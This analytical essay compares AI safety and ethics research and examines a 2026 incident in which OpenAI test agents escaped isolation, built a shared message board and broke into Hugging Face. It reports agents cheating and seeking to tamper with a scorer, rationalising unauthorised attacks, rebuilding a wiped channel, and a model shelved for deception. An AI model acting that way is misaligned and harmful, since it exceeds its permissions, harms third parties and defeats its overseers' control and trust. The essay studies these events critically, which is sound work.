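Several studies have tried to measure these divisions. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues examined the split between technical and normative work. They reviewed 172 papers and found that the field had concentrated on the technical problem of learning what to reward. Work on which values to choose was rarer and mostly general. Utilitarian ideas were popular partly because they fit the mathematics of maximising a score, while most papers based on duties were theoretical. They also write that people trained in the humanities can recognise a moral danger but struggle to express it in a form that engineers can build, and that engineers cannot always explain their work to them.

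The review probably exaggerates the shortage of normative work. Most of the papers came from a database search limited to computer science, up to November 2023, and the other 44 came from the bibliographies of papers already selected. McKinlay and colleagues also dropped papers on governance before the full analysis. One person coded the papers. Philosophers may have written plenty of normative work that the review missed, though computer scientists may not have read it.

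A wider division separates AI safety, which includes technical alignment, from AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and loss of privacy. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept 6,442 about safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

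That figure seems to leave out "mixed" authors, whose papers contained keywords from both fields and who made up 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, this implies about 277 among safety researchers and 214 among ethics researchers. Those 491 collaborations within fields are 83.1 per cent of the total of 591, which leaves no room for mixed authors.

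The figure describes only people whose papers all fall on one side. The separation among them is real, since random pairing would keep only about half of collaborations within a field. But many of the remaining authors may not bridge the fields in any deep sense, because an author could count as mixed by using "interpretability", a safety keyword, and "transparency", an ethics keyword.

Other results in the study are less dramatic than they first appear. Most of the apparent fragility of the connection between the two fields comes from the way a few prolific authors connect everybody. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected,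 compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels. But ethics researchers were even less connected to one another, with only 15.0 per cent of pairs linked within five steps.

Researchers can work separately and still study similar problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers to test the impression that the field is mainly about human extinction. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as images with the wrong labels. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which included extinction risk and systems that resist correction. Much published safety research is therefore ordinary reliability engineering. The search terms favoured this result, though, because they included "robust", a common word in papers about noisy data. The review also left out online forums and most non-peer-reviewed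 papers, where the researchers most worried about extinction often publish.

A larger comparison partly corrects for this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added papers from safety laboratories and individual researchers, and compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics papers covered computer management of workers and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions. Safety papers covered tampering with a system's reward and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. The two fields shared seven concerns, but often asked different questions about them. Five of the seven show this clearly:

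| Shared concern | What ethics papers tend to ask | What safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model | Can the person affected understand the decision and respond? | What happens inside the model, and can people monitor or control it? |
| Test quality | Do the tests measure fairness properly? | Do they measure ability, reliability and misuse properly? |
| Governance | Who is liable for harm? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
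| Training data | Where did it come from, and who owns it? | What has the model memorised, and how well does it generalise? |
| Changing conditions | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working well? |

A safety researcher and an ethics researcher might both notice that the county court's program was trained on records from before the harbour's factory closed. The safety researcher would check whether its predictions had become less accurate, and the ethics researcher would check whether its errors now fell mainly on people who live at the harbour. The same data could answer both questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers have become more similar to ethics papers over time, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific writing more alike. They worked from titles and abstracts, and one of them classified all the papers.

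Some of the division may come from how people define safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this view, an unfair AI program used in court would be a safety problem. They argue that the view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

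Institutions also help to keep a research community together. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines the part of the safety field influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The study covers this community's online forums, careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A computer science student might join a university reading group, find a job at an AI company through the same community, and read her colleagues' research on its forums. Donors also mattered. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave grants to many people and organisations in the community. The community survived when his exchange went bankrupt.

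### What the origin of a belief can show

Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims. That is reasonable if it means knowing where to look for mistakes. Some critics make a stronger suggestion. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who write that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science can publish. A reader might conclude that the field's claims about dangerous AI are false, or at least not worth considering.

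That conclusion rests on the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief false because of where it came from. The salesman who sold the county its program earns a commission, but the program may still be accurate. His praise is hardly any evidence, though, because he would have praised a bad program too. The same is true of a defence lawyer who opposes all risk scores on principle and calls this one inaccurate. The county would learn more from its attendance records than from either of them.

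Alignment researchers have many ties that justify this kind of checking. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers work for the companies whose models they study. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, legal and communications staff examined papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

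One person's account is limited evidence, but it points to a problem that can occur even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a company's researchers complete ten accurate studies of whether its model deceives people, and four of them are alarming. If the reviewers release the six reassuring studies and only one alarming study, outsiders will see seven accurate papers, six of them reassuring. Checking each published paper would not reveal that three alarming studies were withheld. Outsiders would need a list of all the studies the company had begun, or access to run their own.

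Sometimes independent evidence already exists. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, which is a reason not to rely on METR alone for evidence that AI agents cheat. But Britain's AISI, a government body, also found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Independence is a matter of degree, since people move between these organisations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation that METR grew out of, and later headed safety at the American government's testing centre.

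Critics need the same scrutiny. Smart and colleagues found that most value-alignment papers use preferences as a substitute for values. But three of the four papers they chose as a starting point describe ways to train a model on people's preferences or feedback. Papers that cite such work are likely to use preferences too, so this choice made the result more likely. Smart and colleagues had also set out to criticise the field's assumptions, and they did the scoring themselves. Academic critics seldom depend on AI companies for their salaries, but they can build careers on exposing harm. A sociologist who found that a risk score had made a court fairer might have as little reason to publish that finding as a company has to publish an alarming study.

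Judging work by where it comes from would, if done consistently, discredit nearly everyone. Half of Smart and colleagues work for Google or Google DeepMind, and one of the critics of abstraction worked at Microsoft Research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review had support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by a former head of Google. Roytburg and Miller presented their evidence of a gap between safety and ethics at a conference meant to bring the two together. The venue is a good reason to look closely at their 83.1 per cent figure, but the problem with the figure is the missing authors.

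It is also easy to find a motive for whatever people say. Tobacco companies cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, which helped them sell cigarettes. AI companies warn that their products could be catastrophic, and Transformer argues that this helps them too, because they can present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. Both explanations may be right, but if a company has selfish reasons both to admit a danger and to deny it, we can't infer from its motives whether the danger exists.

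Transformer quotes researchers who took a more useful approach to claims that AI systems scheme against people. They took the risk seriously but asked for more rigorous experiments. They noted that a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers, and warned that worried researchers may over-interpret what they see, as they thought some scientists studying language in apes did fifty years ago.

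Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that safety and ethics researchers should also design evaluations together. In the county's case, the salesman and the defence lawyer could agree on the maximum acceptable number of wrong predictions before either saw the attendance records. The county could then use the result without having to trust either of them.

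## Do AI systems act against everyone's purposes?

Political critics such as Cugurullo think some person's will lies behind everything an AI system does. Defenders of technical alignment think a system can do things that its makers, operators and everyone else would have forbidden. For a long time the two sides argued mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and investigators have since published an unusually full account of what the agents did and what the company's staff knew.

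### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had been Wiener's main evidence, answered Wiener's warning in *Science* in September 1960, four months after it appeared there. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. To disagree, he thought, one had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

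Samuel probably mentioned genies because Wiener had. Wiener had also retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener chose such stories because the magic in them grants wishes literally. The paw has no malice toward the family, but it grants the wish through a death the father would have done anything to prevent.

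Samuel's objection works better against another passage in the article, where Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener supposed that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman must often have dominated his master, and concluded that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. But a slave has wishes of his own, which slavery frustrates. Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program has any, so he was assuming what Samuel denied.

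Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) approved of Wiener's 1952 view that the danger of machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. He thought Wiener had later become almost paranoid about automation, and that people who followed him were "flaying the computer for man's failings". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds much the same view. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's so-called rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do".

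That claim can mean two things. If it means that computers carry out their code, it is true of every program, including one that crashes. If it means that the programmers wanted the result, or would have accepted it, nobody can establish it by pointing to the code. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" blurs these meanings. It is natural to say that programmers intended a step they could have foreseen, but much less natural when the program found the step and the programmers would have been horrified by it. The father in the story, for example, intended to get £200 but had no subsidiary intention to kill his son.

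### What the defenders need to assume

Cugurullo's charge of animism, that people imagine life and intentions in objects, fits much of what people have said about computers. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) traced the fear of man-made devices through the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster to the androids of science fiction. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the person accused of animism claims about the machine.

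A machine is *conscious* if it has experiences, such as pain. It has *intentions*, in the full sense, if it has reasons of its own and understands what it is doing, so that blaming it might make sense. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system has either property. Saying that a machine *pursues a goal* is a much weaker claim. It means that the machine's behaviour tends towards some result and that when something blocks one route, the machine finds another, possibly through steps that nobody chose.

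Route-finding software can defeat the purposes of everyone involved, whether or not it is conscious or dislikes anyone. Suppose a bridge closes and a navigation service starts sending lorries to the port down a country lane because its map does not record how narrow the lane is. The lorries get stuck, the drivers lose half a day, the programmers get complaints, and the children at the village school cannot cross the road. If the council closes the lane, the software will send the next lorries down another one just as narrow.

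Alignment researchers have often said that this is all they mean. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called spontaneously evil machine consciousness "vanishingly unlikely" and added that engineers would have no way to address it anyway. He expected trouble to come from objectives that differ, perhaps by accident, from our own. The researchers' case requires a system that finds its own steps toward a result, and people in charge of it who would have rejected some of those steps. It does not require the system to feel resentment or want freedom, and a defender who adds either claim needs further evidence.

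One important difference between the navigation software and a language model is that programmers can read the software's rules and add the widths of the lanes. Samuel assumed that programmers specify the rules even when they don't foresee the results. Developers of a language model instead specify a training process, which produces whatever picks the steps.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased one, on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need. It used weaker safeguards than its products have, and it intended to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents.

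The agents got round both restrictions. They set up a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up work. Between 10 and 13 July, many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and passwords. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

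Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer, because they had quickly worked out a way to cheat. But some had read a public paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had found the answer, and this belief spread.

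The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the operation did not improve their scores, nor did it help the people who wanted an honest measurement of the models' abilities. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion, and OpenAI paused some of its training and still had its largest planned run on hold in late August. It is hard to name anyone whose purpose the break-in served at the time.

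### What the agents knew

OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". CNAS also stressed that no human had directed the intrusion, and treated it as a clear case of misalignment because the models pursued their objective in ways their operators never intended. The most striking evidence for this reading is the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. When a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

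Other agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Some took destructive action of their own to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of the same model, on similar tasks, could evidently either take part in the attack or oppose it.

A critic of animism can object that a model trained on human writing will express hesitation about breaking rules whether or not anything in it hesitates. This is a good reason not to infer from these records that the agents have a conscience. The objection matters less to the defenders, who only need the records to show that the agents had information about the limits and that it failed to stop some of them. Vague instructions may explain other cases of cheating, but they cannot fully explain cases in which an agent wrote that it was breaking the rules.

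The agents' behaviour is better evidence than their words. After an outage, OpenAI's staff closed some of the routes the agents had been using and rebuilt the software that carried the message board, which wiped the board. Agents made a new one within about a day of the tests restarting. One would test whether a system is pursuing a goal in just this way, by closing a route and seeing whether the system finds another. Such a test can't show whether the system is malicious, and Hugging Face's staff saw no malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do.

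OpenAI also looked for the cause of this persistence. During a training run that contributed to the main model, elaborate attempts at cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased, which OpenAI believes resulted from training agents to work in teams. People therefore caused both tendencies, as Samuel would have insisted, but OpenAI wanted neither.

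### What the managers knew

The other reading starts with the company. Nguyen, Meyer and two colleagues examined the incident in a Princeton report on "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which companies can be held accountable. In an article about it, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to both adjectives in the title and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, refuse to treat safety as a property of the model. They argue that an AI system's outputs "are simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". Most of the sequence of decisions they describe comes from OpenAI's own disclosures.

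| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody shut the run down. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Researchers traced it to agents using an internal tool as a message board. Staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5–6 July | A second alert revealed that someone or something had taken over that tool with an administrator's powers. Staff made partial repairs. |
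| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests. |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July. |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were involved. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shut down the research models, then stopped training and running them. |
| 29 July | Staff found one last version still active. |

Nguyen and colleagues list the figure of 1,200 agents under 27 June, but Greenblatt's count covers 7 to 13 July, so it cannot show how much activity the staff could have seen in June. Even without that count, OpenAI's record is bad. The company first saw the problem 45 days before the break-in began, and it restarted the tests three days before the break-in. It says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. If so, staff who knew had failed to tell the decision-makers,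 which is an ordinary management failure.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new precautions followed. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in 2022. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, an OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes every report seriously.

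Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, said in an interview that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomy is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this, because they show that the company had most of the tools it needed but was not using them in these tests. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning but had not run them on the tests. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

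"Perfectly" is still too strong. An extra day's warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had already received warnings in May and June. Loosening the rules for the models was not necessarily careless, because testers who want to know what a model can do have to let it try, as AISI does. Virus researchers likewise sometimes have to work with live viruses. But that need is a reason for stronger containment, and OpenAI weakened its restrictions on the models inside an enclosure that it had already seen them get out of.

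### How a fire starts and how it spreads

Negligence at OpenAI explains why a break-in was possible, but not why hundreds of agents attempted one. Most software doesn't try to get out when it is left unsupervised in an enclosure with a hole in it. Similarly, if a hotel manager props open the fire doors and ignores two alarms, that explains how a fire in the laundry spread to the third floor, and it may be enough to convict the manager, but it doesn't explain why the fire started.

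The manager may also be to blame for the start of the fire, if he bought cheap driers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit research group, makes this kind of criticism. 杨 reports that he blames OpenAI both for poor security and for careless training that left the models inclined to behave dangerously, and that he does not think other AI companies are much better. On his view people are responsible for both failures, but the models still have an inclination that nobody wanted. OpenAI has also moved towards explaining the incident by both security and the models' behaviour. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. According to CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI's technical report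 concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

The two readings also lead to different predictions. If the agents' tendencies matter, similar attempts should occur at companies with different managers and even where containment works, and changing a model's training should change how often it tries. If management matters, serious harm should be concentrated where people ignore warnings, and the same model should do far less damage in a well-run setting.

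So far both sets of predictions have done fairly well. The hundredfold drop shows how much the surroundings matter. On the other side, AISI found that a later OpenAI model attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations. According to 杨, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. Those disclosures rule out an explanation specific to OpenAI, but all four companies may be careless in the same way.

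Choosing between the readings would be a mistake, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each agent that tries to break in has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. Training that left only seven agents trying would cut this to about 3 per cent, and so would security that made each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed, even with all 700 still trying. These figures are invented, and real agents do not work independently. At Hugging Face, hundreds of them were within hours using the way in that one agent had found. Such sharing makes the first success more damaging, whichever method a company uses to prevent it.

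The readings do conflict where their supporters overstate them. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled. If control means being able to stop the agents, they are probably right. Nothing published suggests that the agents resisted once OpenAI began shutting them down, though the company needed nine days from confirming their involvement to find the last active version. But control also means that a system does what its operators intend, and OpenAI lacked that. Wiener compared this lack of control to ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. OpenAI could have switched the agents off on any day in June, but the people with the authority to do it did not understand what was going on.

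They also disagree about what investigators should do. Nguyen and colleagues want them to begin with the company's conduct, and fear that an inquiry into why a model behaved as it did will end up giving the company a defence. METR wants independent researchers to find out what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. As The Decoder explains, that would mean letting outsiders run the models again in similar situations, search the training data and perhaps remove parts of it to see what changes. Engineers who have to build the next model need these experiments, even if a prosecutor does not, because they are the only way to learn what caused the agents' behaviour.

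So far, outsiders have checked the agents' conduct much more thoroughly than the managers'. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation. The public therefore knows about the managers mostly from journalists, employees and OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its account of missed warnings from the company's technical report, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. A company's admissions against itself are usually believable, but they don't replace an inspector who can ask for what the company left out.

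### Forty-four earlier incidents

The Hugging Face attack was by far the largest of its kind that OpenAI has found, but there were earlier warning signs. In May 2026 METR published a risk assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It included 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention, for example by faking results or leaving a test environment.

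METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Motive covers whether agents might attempt something harmful, and opportunity covers whether the attempt could get past the safeguards, so METR had separated the two parts of the July dispute before the dispute began. METR focused on "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

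*Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains that METR took 18 of the 44 incidents from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The 18 from its own tests were the most interesting of more than a hundred cheating solutions. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend more on which companies publish incidents than on whose agents behave worst, because a company that looked less carefully or kept quiet would appear better. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, so the collection cannot show how often incidents occur. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, graded how serious each case was.

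Other features of the exercise probably make its findings too mild. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and could remove information about themselves. METR also admits it depends on good relations with them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

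The collection supports the defenders' factual claim, because METR left out tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving and believes most of the public cases happened in real use. In each case an agent did something its user clearly had not wanted. The cases show that this happened before July, in models from more than one company, but a few dozen selected cases cannot show that such behaviour is common or that it will get worse as models improve.

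One fear is that talk of misalignment will let companies escape blame. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Nguyen and colleagues worry that the company will present the attack as new and impossible to anticipate. But OpenAI had taken part in METR's assessment, which warned that agents might well try such things, and its own staff had watched an agent reach the internet on 26 May. Evidence that agents pursue goals in ways nobody chose makes it harder for a company to call the next break-in unforeseeable. It also makes OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July look worse.

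## Does anyone control the pace and direction of AI development?

OpenAI's executives reportedly told worried employees that testing had to be done quickly so that new models could come out on time. Political critics see that kind of hurry as a strategy chosen by a few people who could have chosen differently. Company leaders say that whoever slows down alone will lose to rivals who don't, and they and the critics could both be right.

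### A race that neither company wants

Suppose only two companies, Alder and Birch, build advanced AI. Each has to choose between racing and slowing down to spend more time on safety, without knowing what the other will do. The scores in the table show how much each company's directors would like each outcome, counting both profit and safety, with Alder's score first.

| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
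|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch slows down, Alder gets 3 by slowing down too, but 4 by racing, because it wins Birch's customers. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore one point better for Alder whatever Birch does, and the same reasoning applies to Birch. Both companies race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

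Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI industry. The directors in the example know what they are doing, and the technology has no momentum of its own, yet nobody decided that the industry would race. Alder's directors could have slowed their own company, but they could not have got both companies to 3 by themselves.

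The result depends on the scores. Suppose racing is dangerous even for the winner, so that racing while the other company slows down scores only 2.5. Alder now does best by doing whatever Birch does. Each company would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, so a believable promise might be enough to stop the race. With the original scores, a promise would do little because each company would gain by breaking it. Executives who think winning the race could be catastrophic should be closer to the case with the lower score, and should find it easier to reach an agreement than the usual talk of a prisoner's dilemma suggests.

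### Marx and the Staffordshire potters

Marx described the same predicament in the chapter of *Capital* on the working day. He wrote that overwork did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because competition confronts him with "external coercive laws". In a footnote he mentioned 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, that petitioned for legislation in 1863. The firms deplored children's long working hours but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them.

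Another of his examples gives some support to the potters' view. Cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period ending in 1871. According to Marx, the richer firms used the fall in production to expand at the expense of the smaller ones.

This complicates Cugurullo's argument, which takes from Marx the idea of a master behind the machine. The master decides when his own mill opens, but he cannot stop a competitor from opening earlier. Marx himself wrote in his preface that his approach was less able than any other to make an individual responsible for social relations "whose creature he socially remains". Winner's question of what governs, as well as who governs, also applies to the potters' position.

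A Marxist can answer that the claim was always about a class. Manufacturers competed, but together they owned the potteries, and the children had no say whichever firm did best. This answer supports the claim that a minority holds the power and most people are shut out, but it doesn't show that anybody sets the pace, because the members of a class can hold all the power between them and still be unable to act together.

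### What AI workers asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A week later there were more than 1,300, according to Congressman Gottheimer's statement of support, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

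The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow development later, but did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

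Their reasoning closely resembled Alder's. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that since nobody is willing to stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had likened his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

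People racing to develop AI have an obvious interest in saying that they cannot stop. The signatures on the open letter also don't show what most AI workers think. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a count that used LinkedIn employee totals to estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. But some signatories help set the pace at their own companies, so they should understand the dangers they fear.

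Signing a request for a way to slow AI is also easier than slowing down. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The chief scientist evidently cannot speak for Meta or set its pace.

Competition also affects the direction of AI development. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. A company that automates its research can expect its next model sooner, so its rivals have to automate too or risk falling behind. Companies have more freedom over products that do not speed up research. A company that refused to sell a model to the police would lose some revenue, but its next model would be no worse. Identifiable people therefore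 have a good deal of control over what AI is used for, but less over the push to automate AI research.

### OpenAI holds back a model

Within two months, OpenAI showed that a company can pause work without waiting for its rivals. In August it said it was pausing some work on its models. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and hours later it paused the training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) called this the company's second halt in three months.

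On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

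Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that OpenAI's decision came at a bad time, the day before its annual event for developers, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He gave OpenAI credit, but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making the decision at all.

This shows that competition does not make restraint impossible. Alder can always choose to slow down, and when it says it can't, it means that slowing down would hurt it. Restraint may sometimes even be in a company's own interest. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and releasing a more deceptive model could have harmed it more than waiting.

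The episode is much weaker evidence about the industry's pace. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. By early December, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI had given up one release and perhaps a couple of months, and no rival had to wait for it. Jackson thought Anthropic might want to take advantage of the delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had "huge incentives" to rush out their own models.

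Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If Alder is six months ahead of Birch, it can devote six months to safety without falling behind. The choice is therefore less stark than in the table for a company with a lead, but a company without one would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

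### Three trillion dollars in commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web that month. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Commitments like these make it harder for a company to slow down alone, even when they don't change the advantage of racing. Suppose Alder and Birch have each signed leases that cost 1.5 points whatever they do next. Every score in the table falls by 1.5, so racing is still one point better than slowing down, but a company that slows down alone now gets −0.5 instead of 1. Directors who might have accepted a bad year for the sake of safety are much less likely to accept bankruptcy.

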